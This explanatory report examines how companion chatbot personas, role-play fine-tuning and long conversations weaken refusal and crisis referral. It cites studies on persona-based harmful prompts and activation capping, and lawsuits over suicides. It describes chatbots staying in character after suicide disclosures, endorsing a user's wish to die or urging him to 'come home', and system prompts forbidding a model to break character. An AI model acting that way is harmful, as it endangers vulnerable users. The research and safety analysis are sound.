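# Immersive role-play and persona adherence overriding chatbot safety behavior

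## Companion chatbots and the safety behavior expected of them

A companion chatbot is one that people use as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character rather than as a tool for tasks. It plays a persona, a character with a name, traits, a backstory and some relationship to the user. Users, journalists and researchers have documented conversations in which these products stayed in persona after a user disclosed suicidal thoughts or spoke of dying to be with the bot. Plaintiffs allege similar behavior by general assistants that people turned into companions. A user in that situation needs the chatbot to break character, which means dropping the persona, speaking as an AI system or on behalf of the service, and helping the user reach another person.

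Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour. In other countries, they can call a local crisis line or the emergency number.

### The parts of a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is built on a base language model, a program trained on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage. By itself, the model has no name and no history with anyone, so the company supplies these as text. For every reply, the company's software assembles a document, and the model continues it by writing the next message. The document starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the service that the user usually never sees. On a companion app, these include the persona. The rest of the document is the conversation so far, ending with the user's newest message.

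*Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) assigns a persona to a model with a simple prompt containing a list of persona attributes, the dialogue history, and an instruction to answer the partner while keeping the persona. A version for conversations in which the partner needs comfort also forbids the model to reveal that it is an AI or that it is role-playing. A model that followed this instruction strictly could not break character, whatever the user disclosed.

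Months of conversation produce more text than the software can usefully pass to the model with each message, so companion apps keep a memory. For a study of 102 users, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, built a working imitation of Character.AI, the best-known companion service. They gave each character a long-term store of persona facts and added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches saved text for passages relevant to the current message and adds them to what the model reads. This matters for safety because something a user confided last week reaches the model only if the search finds it.

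Some developers also train the model further on role-play. Deng and colleagues compare this with writing the persona into the system prompt, which is quick enough for ordinary users to create their own characters. Further training makes the model keep to its role more faithfully but requires much more data and computing power. Both methods aim for persona adherence, which is how consistently a model speaks and acts as its persona. The user's immersion, the sense of being inside an unbroken story or relationship, depends on this consistency.

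On Character.AI, users create characters by writing prompts, so the same underlying model can speak as a best friend in one chat and as a bully or a "therapist" in the next. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) describes characters ranging from video-game heroes to imitations of Elon Musk, and *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of characters in the tens of millions. Replika and Nomi instead each center on a personal companion that the user names and shapes, and much of the appeal lies in the shared history. When Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika as a romantic partner in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), they first ran a round of early-relationship conversations to fill its memory.

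General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini don't come with a romantic or fictional persona, but users give them one in the settings or in conversation. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, on behalf of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. They found that 19% had named their bot, 16% had customized its personality, and 28% had told it how to treat them. Whether a product comes with a persona still matters. In simulated crisis conversations, Liao and colleagues counted about 15 harmful behaviors per conversation from companion apps and 5 from general assistants, though xAI's Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companions.

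### Where safety behavior can sit

A crisis disclosure is a message in which the user states or implies thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Several parts of the system can respond, each with different strengths.

Training has the deepest effect on a chatbot's safety behavior. A developer can reward a model for recognizing a disclosure, asking about it with care, declining to produce harmful content (a refusal) and directing the user to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person (a referral). Because the model processes the whole conversation, it can recognize a hint that makes sense only in light of something the user wrote forty messages earlier. But training makes a good reply likely without guaranteeing it. Long role-play can make a good reply less likely, and a company that retrains another developer's model on romance or drama may weaken its original safety behavior.

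A companion chatbot service can easily add a system prompt rule requiring the model to leave the persona and give a crisis number on any mention of suicide, and it can change the wording in an afternoon. But the same prompt also contains the persona, so the two sets of instructions may conflict, and on a platform of user-made characters the company writes only part of that prompt.

A company can run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as risky, on the user's messages, on the chatbot's replies before the user sees them, or on both. Because the classifier plays no character, the persona influences it much less. It can catch a disclosure that the companion model would have answered in character, or block a reply that encourages suicide. The company decides how to respond to a flagged message, for example with a block, a crisis notice, a switch to another model, or a review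 by staff. If the company only blocks the message, a user who has just confided something painful gets a policy warning and no referral to support. Of the four companion services that answered questions for eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, only Character.AI directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages between July and September 2025. Making a classifier less sensitive, so that it interrupts fewer people who are writing a sad story, also lets through more of the euphemisms people often use to talk about dying.

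A banner or pop-up with a crisis number comes from the company rather than the character, and its wording doesn't change with the mood of the story. It is the most dependable way to show the user a correct number, but it can't ask a question or respond to the answer. If the companion's next message continues the scene, the user gets two contradictory signals and may well trust the companion, which has a name and a shared history with them, over the banner.

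Human review is better than any label for judging an ambiguous conversation, but it usually happens after the fact. It also exposes conversations that users may have thought were private. One respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", and the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that only 31% of companion users had much trust in the privacy of their chats. If a service passes conversations to staff, users may withhold some of the disclosures it hopes to act on.

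Outsiders seldom learn which of these safeguards failed in a given case. Liao and colleagues tested finished products through their public interfaces and could not determine whether bad replies came from the system prompt, the training or some other control.

### Ideation, planning and an adequate response

Clinicians distinguish suicidal ideation from planning, though people commonly describe both as "being suicidal." Ideation is thinking about suicide, and may go no further than a wish not to wake up. Planning means the person has chosen a method or a time.

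Liao and colleagues base their test on two clinical theories, the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide and the Three-Step Theory. Both hold that the causes of suicidal thoughts differ from the causes of acting on them. In the Three-Step Theory, pain combined with hopelessness produces the thoughts, connection to other people or to a purpose keeps them from growing, and the capacity to act determines whether an attempt follows. Patient listening and renewed ties to others can greatly help someone who is thinking about suicide. Someone with a plan may be in danger within hours, so the chatbot's reply has to bring in another person at once. The researchers also say that people thinking about suicide tend to want a chatbot to affirm their thoughts, while people planning it may want information. A companion that keeps agreeing and answering therefore becomes more dangerous once the user starts planning.

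The sensible yardstick for a chatbot is the trained layperson who happens to be there first. Nobody expects that person to provide therapy. Mental Health First Aid, a training program for the public, teaches five steps under the acronym ALGEE: assess the risk of suicide or harm, listen without judgment, give reassurance and information, encourage professional help, and encourage self-help and other support. In plainer terms the first responder notices, asks, listens, refers and helps keep the person safe. Many people hesitate to ask, for fear of planting the idea, but suicide research has not borne that fear out. For a chatbot the steps come to something like this:

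| Step | User discloses ideation | User discloses planning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Take hints and euphemisms as possible disclosures | Take any mention of a means or a time as an emergency |
| Ask | Ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide | Ask whether the user is in danger now and whether anyone is nearby |
| Listen | Let the user talk, without agreeing that death would be a relief | Stay in contact, in short and clear messages |
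| Refer | Offer a crisis line and encourage the user to see a clinician or confide in someone they trust | Urge the user to contact a crisis line or emergency services immediately |
| Keep safe | Talk through what has helped before and whom to contact if things get worse | Encourage distance from anything dangerous and the company of another person |

A chatbot cannot be physically present, so at the planning stage it helps mostly by getting another person involved quickly. Liao and colleagues mark an entire conversation as harmful if any reply in it is harmful, because practical help toward an attempt does damage however warmly the chatbot listened beforehand. Their list of harmful behaviors also includes less obvious failures, such as making light of the risk, shaming the user, or drawing them away from other people.

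Six outside reviewers, including a counselling psychologist, checked the definitions behind this scheme and accepted nearly all of them. Only four agreed with the definition of early warning signs, where ordinary unhappiness starts to become risk, and only four with the definition of "substituting professional care". The researchers then revised the wording. The standard itself is open to similar disagreement. People can argue about when a sympathetic chat starts to replace a therapist, but there is far less to argue about once the user has named a time.

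### How many people use chatbots this way

Dedicated companion apps account for the smaller part of this use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center estimates that 27% of US adult internet users had used AI for at least one social or emotional purpose in the six months before May 2026. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. The 27% is a broad measure because it includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. Only 9% of the group had used one for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users, but 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people.

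Young adults in relationships report much more romantic use. The Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. According to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married said they regularly talked to a romantic AI chatbot. The age range and question differ from Elon's, so the two figures do not show a trend.

The same pattern holds among children. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8%, or about 200,000 children nationally, had used a companion. Yet more than half of those who had used either had done so for things such as talking about feelings or getting advice on a personal situation. In the United States, 65% of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17 had used AI in their free time, and 47% of teenagers did so at least weekly,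 according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, asked more directly about distress. Its *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a sample of more than 5,500 students, collected between October 2025 and April 2026. The students came from 21 US schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so the sample may not represent the country. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when they felt stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, as NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported. Students who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, cautioned that the data cannot show whether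 AI use worsens mental health or whether students already in distress seek it out. Either way, a chatbot that teenagers consult when they feel overwhelmed will receive crisis disclosures, whatever its makers intended.

Company user totals are rougher. Deng and colleagues cite more than 28 million monthly users for Character.AI and over 30 million registered accounts for Replika in mid-2024. Some registered accounts may be long dormant. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later gave 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day in chat, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. These Character.AI figures predate November 2025, when the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s.

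### What a complaint, a ruling and a settlement establish

Most of the public detail about individual deaths in which a chatbot's role is alleged comes from lawsuits. A complaint, the document that opens a case, contains the plaintiff's allegations, often with chat excerpts that the plaintiff's lawyers chose. Even if the excerpts are genuine, they don't show the rest of the conversation. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so even a complete chat log would not be enough to determine how much a chatbot contributed.

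When a company asks a US court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Letting the case proceed is not a finding about what the chatbot did. A jury or judge makes such findings later, after weighing evidence from both sides, and a higher court may still overturn the judgment.

A settlement ends a dispute by agreement, usually for money and without admission of liability. It may reflect a strong claim, or a defendant's wish to avoid a trial and the disclosure of internal documents. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the company's withdrawal of open-ended chat for minors to the suits against it. Settling those suits would not establish whether their allegations are true.

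## Why staying in character competes with refusal and referral

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the task as finding which token is most likely to come next, given the text so far and supposing that text comes from the same body of public writing the model learned from. The model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), a probability for each possible next token given the n tokens before it. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete.

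A chatbot on a companion app continues a text made up of the persona description and the conversation so far, so it is likely to write what a person who fits that description, and has talked that way, would plausibly say next. Suppose the persona is a medieval queen, and after an hour of courtly talk the user writes that they no longer want to live. Queens in novels and plays comfort, command, pray and make speeches about honor. Telephones don't exist in their world, so the queen is very unlikely to give the user a crisis line number. A jealous girlfriend persona could mention one without anachronism, but jealous lovers in fiction plead, accuse and demand proof of love, and telling the user to confide in somebody else would contradict her defining trait.

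The first few words of a reply can also determine whether the user gets a referral. Each later token has to fit the words before it, and a notice from the service fits badly after an opening like "My lord".

Refusal is easier to fit into a story than referral. A chatbot playing a queen can forbid a subject to come to harm and stay in character, though for one playing a villain even refusal is out of character. A referral has to bring in details from outside the story, such as a phone number and a present-day organization. A companion chatbot may therefore decline, even movingly, to go along with something dangerous and still leave the user with nobody to call.

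Shanahan and his co-authors deliberately describe the raw model, before a developer trains it for safety. Safety training makes a referral much more likely after a disclosure and counteracts the story's pressure to stay in character. Their account still applies to the trained product in one respect, because the helpful assistant is also a part the model plays. They conclude that with such systems "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, a companion that breaks character moves from one role to another, and safety depends on how strongly the training favors the assistant's role when the rest of the text favors the queen's.

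They also compare the model to a player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object. When asked to reveal the object, the model names something consistent with its earlier answers, but it may name something else if the user regenerates the reply. Similarly, the conversation so far leaves many possible characters open, and each reply samples from them. The same disclosure after the same conversation could therefore produce a referral on the first try and a declaration of love on the second, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which was more likely.

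### A toy calculation

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a product. Suppose that at the start of a conversation, safety training makes the odds 20 to 1 that the model answers a disclosure with a referral rather than an in-character reply. Suppose also that each turn the model has already spent in character multiplies those odds by 0.7, because another speech from the queen is more typical of a text that continues with her than of one in which she gives way to a helpline. After n turns, the odds are 20 × 0.7ⁿ.

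| In-character turns before the disclosure | Odds of a referral | Chance of a referral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 8 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.6 to 1 | 36% |

Each turn has only a small effect, but between the eighth and ninth turns the in-character reply becomes more likely than refusal or referral. Even at the start, about one disclosure in 21 would get an in-character reply.

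This calculation has some experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a growing list of questions answered as a person with a certain personality, such as a narcissist, would answer them. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that person would. A few examples changed little, then the probability rose steeply and leveled off. They described this pattern with the same calculation, multiplying the starting odds by the weight of the evidence, and their predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98.

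They also found that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples, so a constant factor of 0.7 per turn lowers the odds too quickly. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of turns, the odds would still be about 6.5 to 1 after ten turns and wouldn't be even until around turn 70. This growth rate is also invented, but it shows how much the result depends on the real rate, which is unknown for any companion app.

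The calculation also leaves out other factors. The newest message may matter more than the whole history, and a plain statement of suicidal intent is strong evidence for a different reply. There are more than two possible replies, since a chatbot playing a modern friend can stay in character and still urge the user to call someone. A safety classifier may intervene or a banner may appear, whatever the model writes. The persona can also fade over a long conversation.

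### Instructions to stay in character

The simplest cause is an instruction in the system prompt never to leave the character, which companies and character creators write for partly commercial reasons. Developers train models to follow the system prompt closely because businesses put their rules there, so a referral in the service's own voice is an unlikely continuation of the role-play and also breaks the model's instructions.

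*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding explicitly unsafe guidelines to the system prompt, without any retraining, cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 91.4% to 63.3%. An instruction to stay in character is milder, so on its own it probably reduces refusals less.

The system prompt also appears to influence the model in a way the conversation does not. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) starts from a case in which an AI agent lost its persona although the conversation still described it. The paper treats the system prompt as a "privileged scaffold" that helps tie the character to the speaker. If that is right, a companion service has more influence over the model than its users do, because it writes the system prompt, and it can use that influence to support safety or to undermine it. Deng and colleagues propose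 as the core principle for such products that keeping a persona coherent must never come before the user's safety. A prompt that requires the model to stay in character at all times, with no exception for a crisis, reverses that priority.

### Training for role-play

To measure how much retraining a model on role-play reduces its safety, Zhao and his co-authors trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, one for each character in a public collection of role-play data. They scored role-play by how closely the answers matched the collection's reference answers, and safety by how many of 520 harmful requests each copy refused. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

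Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of the requests, Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7%, and Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Queen Catherine refused 94%, which supports the point that a queen can refuse in character.

Much of the damage is avoidable. The researchers built a training method that scores each example by how much a role-playing version of the model prefers it and how much a version with unsafe instructions prefers it. Where the unsafe preference is stronger, the method adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers. Across ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, the original Llama model refused 95% on average. Ordinary role-play training lowered that to 73%, while the new method kept it at 87% with about the same role-play scores.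 Ordinary training lowered the refusal rate less for Google's Gemma 2 9B, from 98% to 91%.

The study also tested ways to protect the ordinary role-play models as they generate replies, without retraining. The best method restored refusals almost to their original level but lost about half of the improvement in role-play. This is some evidence of a real trade-off, though a smaller one than the first figures suggest.

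These findings are limited because the models had nine billion parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than the best commercial models. The tests also did not measure whether a character recognized a disclosure or gave a referral, and a crisis calls for both, as well as refusing harmful requests.

### What kind of character it is

The gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine suggests that a character's traits affect safety, and the largest study of real platforms found the same pattern. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) tested 16 services where users create characters, including Character.AI, with 5,000 difficult questions from an established safety test. On each service they questioned 100 of the most popular characters and 100 chosen at random, opening a new chat for every question. The services gave unsafe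 answers 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Rates ranged from about 39% to about 80% across the services, while no general model exceeded 25%.

Characters on one service also differed from each other by more than chance allows. To compare characters across services, Wei and colleagues subtracted each service's average from the character's own rate:

| Character | Unsafe answers compared with the service's average |
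|---|---|
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points more |
| Enemy of the user | 8 points more |
| Illicit lover ("paramour") | 7 points more |
| Friend of the user | 4 points fewer |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points fewer |

Popular characters did worse on safety than random ones on 13 of the 16 services, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. The researchers trained a program to identify the less safe characters from their features alone, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

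The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% can't be attributed to personas alone, because many of these services retrain their own models and choose their own prompts, and some deliberately permit content that general models refuse. The test also had no self-harm category and used single questions, which don't resemble a long friendship. Differences between characters on the same service are better evidence of persona effects, though some services let users choose the underlying model.

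*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the persona within a single model. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist, with a short instruction setting each persona. Two other models rated how much each answer comforted the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, or agreed with the poster's account of it. Both personas comforted more than the model did without one. The friend agreed more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist agreed less and offered more new perspectives.

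Agreeing with a user is itself a risk when the user says "nobody would miss me". Friend characters were among the safer ones on the platforms because the test there used requests for harmful content, and friendly characters produce less of it. In this experiment, the friend was the riskier persona. Its agreement was also hard to notice. Ordinary raters caught only 60% of the agreeing answers that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they judged the three versions about equally helpful. People venting drew more agreement than people asking for advice, and a disclosure of despair is probably more like venting.

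Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, and the posts were not about suicide. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on crisis disclosures with a devoted or fatalistic character. The reasoning still applies, because a devoted character would more naturally say "I will always be here" than "please tell your sister", and a fatalistic one would naturally treat a death as destined. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 16 companion users. The users' accounts suggested that the role's personality was one of three things that shaped how risk developed, along with the user's own loneliness, anxiety or depression and the pattern of the exchanges.

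### Long conversations

According to Shanahan, the persona description only sets the starting character, which the conversation extends and can overwrite. A user may unintentionally steer the model into a quite different role. Love triangles are such a common plot that the right kind of conversation will lead the model to play a rejected lover, regardless of the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

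Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, measured how conversation length affects the safety of companion chatbots. (This Liao is not the one behind the crisis test in the previous section.) They wrote 1,300 situations, each with a user, a matching companion character and a reason for the user to turn to it, and had ten models play the companion. Another model played the user and tried to elicit one of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm. It succeeded in 9.8% of conversations over one turn, 19.7% over three, 25.1% over five and 28.1% over seven.

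A longer conversation offers more chances to fail, so a rising total of failures doesn't mean that each reply gets riskier. The researchers report that about 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations first went wrong at the opening reply, about 5.6% at each of the next two, 3.9% at each of turns four and five, and 2.2% at each of the last two. In the toy calculation the risk grows with every turn, but here first failures became rarer after the third. Part of the reason may be that the weakest models failed early, leaving the more robust ones. The simulated user may also have pushed hardest early on. The figures support testing over many turns much better than they support the idea that safety declines steadily, and seven turns are very few compared with months of daily conversation.

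There is evidence that long conversations also weaken a persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. Some models went back to their default behavior, which could help a user in crisis if the default is a careful assistant. But the same system prompt may contain the rule about crisis lines, and that rule would weaken along with the persona. The recent conversation would still influence the model, and on a companion app that is mostly romance or drama. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) shows more generally that text a model has merely read or produced can shift its stated views and its actions, even when nobody is trying to persuade it.

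### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal activity in *The Assistant Axis*, whereas the studies so far looked at what models wrote. As a model processes text, each layer of its network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers asked whether playing a character moves that point in a consistent direction.

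The researchers had three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and jester. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. For each role, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the answers in which it really took on the role, which gave them one point per role. The direction in which these points differed most was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The ordinary assistant, with no role to play, was almost at the far edge of the consultants' end. The assistant axis is the line from the average role to the ordinary assistant.

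Pushing a model's activations along this line, away from the assistant, made it more likely to claim a human name and past, and a stronger push often gave it a mystical, theatrical style. Models pushed toward the assistant gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to elicit them. In versions of two models without assistant training, the axis already favored helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. That fits Shanahan's view of the assistant as one more character drawn from human writing.

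To measure drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, and recorded where each reply fell on the axis. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three AIs that played the user.

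The researchers found that requests for practical instructions and technical explanations kept the model close to its assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience or write in a particular voice moved it away. A crisis disclosure is an emotional disclosure of the most serious kind, so it may push the model away from that persona when the user most needs it, even if nobody has assigned the model a character.

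The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply would land, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The first result counts against the toy calculation, which attributes the effect entirely to the conversation history. A few practical questions could also bring a model back to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker and was giving unethical information. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to that range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

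The researchers gave Qwen a role, asked it a harmless question and then asked it a harmful one. The further its first answer was from its usual assistant persona, the more often its second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Very few harmful answers followed a first answer close to that persona. Distance did not fully determine harm, though, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon's answers were much more harmful.

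The remedy they tried, activation capping, sets a floor under the model's position on the axis. If h is the list of activations, v the direction of the axis and τ the floor, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. With the floor at 5 and the position at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. With the position at 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula moves the activations 3 units back toward the assistant. The researchers set the floor at about the assistant's typical position and applied it in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

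Capping cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen still took on roles, but it refused harmful requests or steered them toward lawful alternatives.

Two example conversations from Lu and colleagues come close to this report's subject. In one, Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user who grew attached to it, but it then claimed a special bond and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In the other, Qwen promised an isolated user lasting companionship and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the replies kept the warm tone and suggested contact with other people, and the capped Llama recognized the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu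 and colleagues don't claim that these replies were the best way to handle a person at risk. Their users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time or used step-by-step reasoning.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed a conversation from the same research with Qwen and applied the cap only to the tokens the model wrote. That was enough to keep the replies near the assistant. The model's position while it read the user's messages hardly depended on which character was answering. So the character seems to be active only while the model writes, and a service could in principle intervene at the start of any reply, however long the role-play has lasted.

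*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in very long coding sessions and found that some drifted from the assistant's usual manner. Lu's team had found little drift in coding conversations, but only over 15 turns. In the long sessions, a single reminder of the assistant's role largely restored its usual manner, while shortening the history, as software does when a conversation outgrows the model's limit, did not reliably do so. Neither finding comes from a companion app, and a persona that a company wrote on purpose may be harder to shift than a gradual change of tone.

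### How much depends on the model

Lu's team also compared models with and without a persona. The three models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly. When given a persona chosen as likely to comply, they did so between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. The persona prompts were hostile, so the higher rates show the extreme effect a persona can have on a model with weak defenses.

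At the other end, some models play a companion with very few failures. The companions in *CompanionSafe* all had a persona, a relationship with the user and a simulated user pressing for harm, and the results differed by a factor of more than ten:

| Model playing the companion | Unsafe after 1 turn | Unsafe after 7 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
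| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |

A persona does not defeat safety training by itself, since at least one model stayed near 5% after seven turns of pressure. The table also shows that short tests can mislead, because MiniMax-M3 looked slightly safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash after one turn but was more than twice as bad after seven. There was no consistent difference between open and closed models, and each group had strong and weak ones.

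GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model, had failure rates close to zero on several kinds of ordinary harmful content but failed 27% of the time on infidelity, one of the harms specific to a relationship. It also agreed more with distressed people when Chi's team asked it to be a friend. *CompanionSafe* didn't test the same situations without a persona, so its results can't show how much safety each model lost by playing a companion. They do show that a company's choice of model matters a great deal for safety, and that playing a companion doesn't make a failure rate like Qwen's unavoidable.

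A model can also do badly with no companion persona. Grok 4.3 did in the crisis test by Liao and colleagues, and the Llama model in Lu's example started out as an ordinary, cautious assistant before it endorsed a suicidal wish. Removing the character from the system prompt would eliminate one cause but leave others, above all the model's tendency to go along with whatever a distressed person says.

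## Talk of death as reunion in romantic role-play

Unlike human couples, a person and the chatbot they love live in different worlds. Stories about separated lovers tend to reunite them, so these role-plays often turn to talk of coming home, crossing over or being together at last. In the story these phrases describe a journey, but hymns and obituaries use them for death. A user who writes "I'm coming home to you" may be making a romantic promise or announcing an intention to die by suicide, and may move from one meaning to the other over several weeks without changing the phrase.

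The first widely reported death of this kind happened in Belgium. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* described a man in his thirties, under the pseudonym Pierre, who had spent about six weeks confiding his dread of climate change to "Eliza", a character on the companion app Chai. His widow shared messages in which Eliza promised that the two would live together in paradise. He had offered to give up his life if Eliza would save the planet. The widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations, though nobody can establish that. Chai then added a notice pointing users to help when they mentioned suicide, but a promise of paradise would not necessarily trigger it.

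### Sewell Setzer and "coming home"

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months with a Character.AI persona modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, and *The New York Times* printed excerpts from his chats.

In an earlier excerpt, Setzer told the character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. He said he wanted to be free from the world and from himself. "Don't talk like that," the character replied. She said she would not let him hurt himself or leave her, and that she would die if she lost him. Setzer answered that maybe they could die together and be free together.

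The character refused but did not refer him to help, as one would expect from a chatbot playing a queen. The reply also tied his survival to the romance. Once she had said she would die without him, a shared death fitted the story, and he proposed one in his next message.

On February 28, Setzer told the character that he loved her and would soon come home to her. She asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he could come right now, she replied, "please do, my sweet king". The complaint alleges that he took his life moments later, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

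That last exchange reads as an ordinary love scene, in which a lover says he is on his way and the beloved tells him to hurry. The complaint gives "home" a darker sense, alleging that the chatbots left Setzer with a "desire to no longer live outside" the service's world. The title of Turkle and Pataranutaporn's *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot* reflects a similar reading. This reading fits the excerpts, but a few messages can't establish why Setzer died. A judge let the suit proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had ruled on that question.

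### What explicit words catch

A filter that searched for words such as "suicide" and "kill myself" would have caught the earlier conversation and missed the last one. Setzer's language became less explicit as the danger grew. His "right now" message was the more urgent one because it gave a time. In October 2024 Character.AI announced that certain phrases about self-harm or suicide would trigger a pop-up with a crisis line. Setzer used no such phrase in the published final exchange, so a defendant could also argue that nobody mentioned suicide.

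A more capable classifier that reads one message at a time would have the same trouble, since the sentence contains no sign of distress. The evidence is in earlier messages, where he disclosed suicidal thoughts and suggested dying together, and an app's memory search may not retrieve them.

Some invented numbers show how much the history matters. Suppose that one in 10,000 messages about "coming home" on a companion app comes from a user who means suicide. A filter that stopped all such messages would interrupt 9,999 people for every one it was looking for, and the company would soon switch it off. Now suppose the filter also checks whether the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts before. Say that half of the users who mean suicide have done so, compared with one in 200 of the others. By Bayes' rule, an earlier disclosure multiplies the odds by

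0.5 / 0.005 = 100

and the chance that the message is about suicide rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. Ninety-nine of every hundred interruptions would still reach somebody who was safe. That is a poor basis for locking an account, but quite a good one for asking the user plainly whether coming home means dying.

### Jonathan Gavalas and "transference"

The record is much longer for Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide on October 2, 2025, after weeks of conversation with Google's Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, found chat logs that came to 2,000 printed pages and sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in March 2026. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), published in *TIME*, describes the complaint. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) also draws on transcripts that *The Wall Street Journal*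 reviewed, which include replies that support Google's side as well as replies that support the family's.

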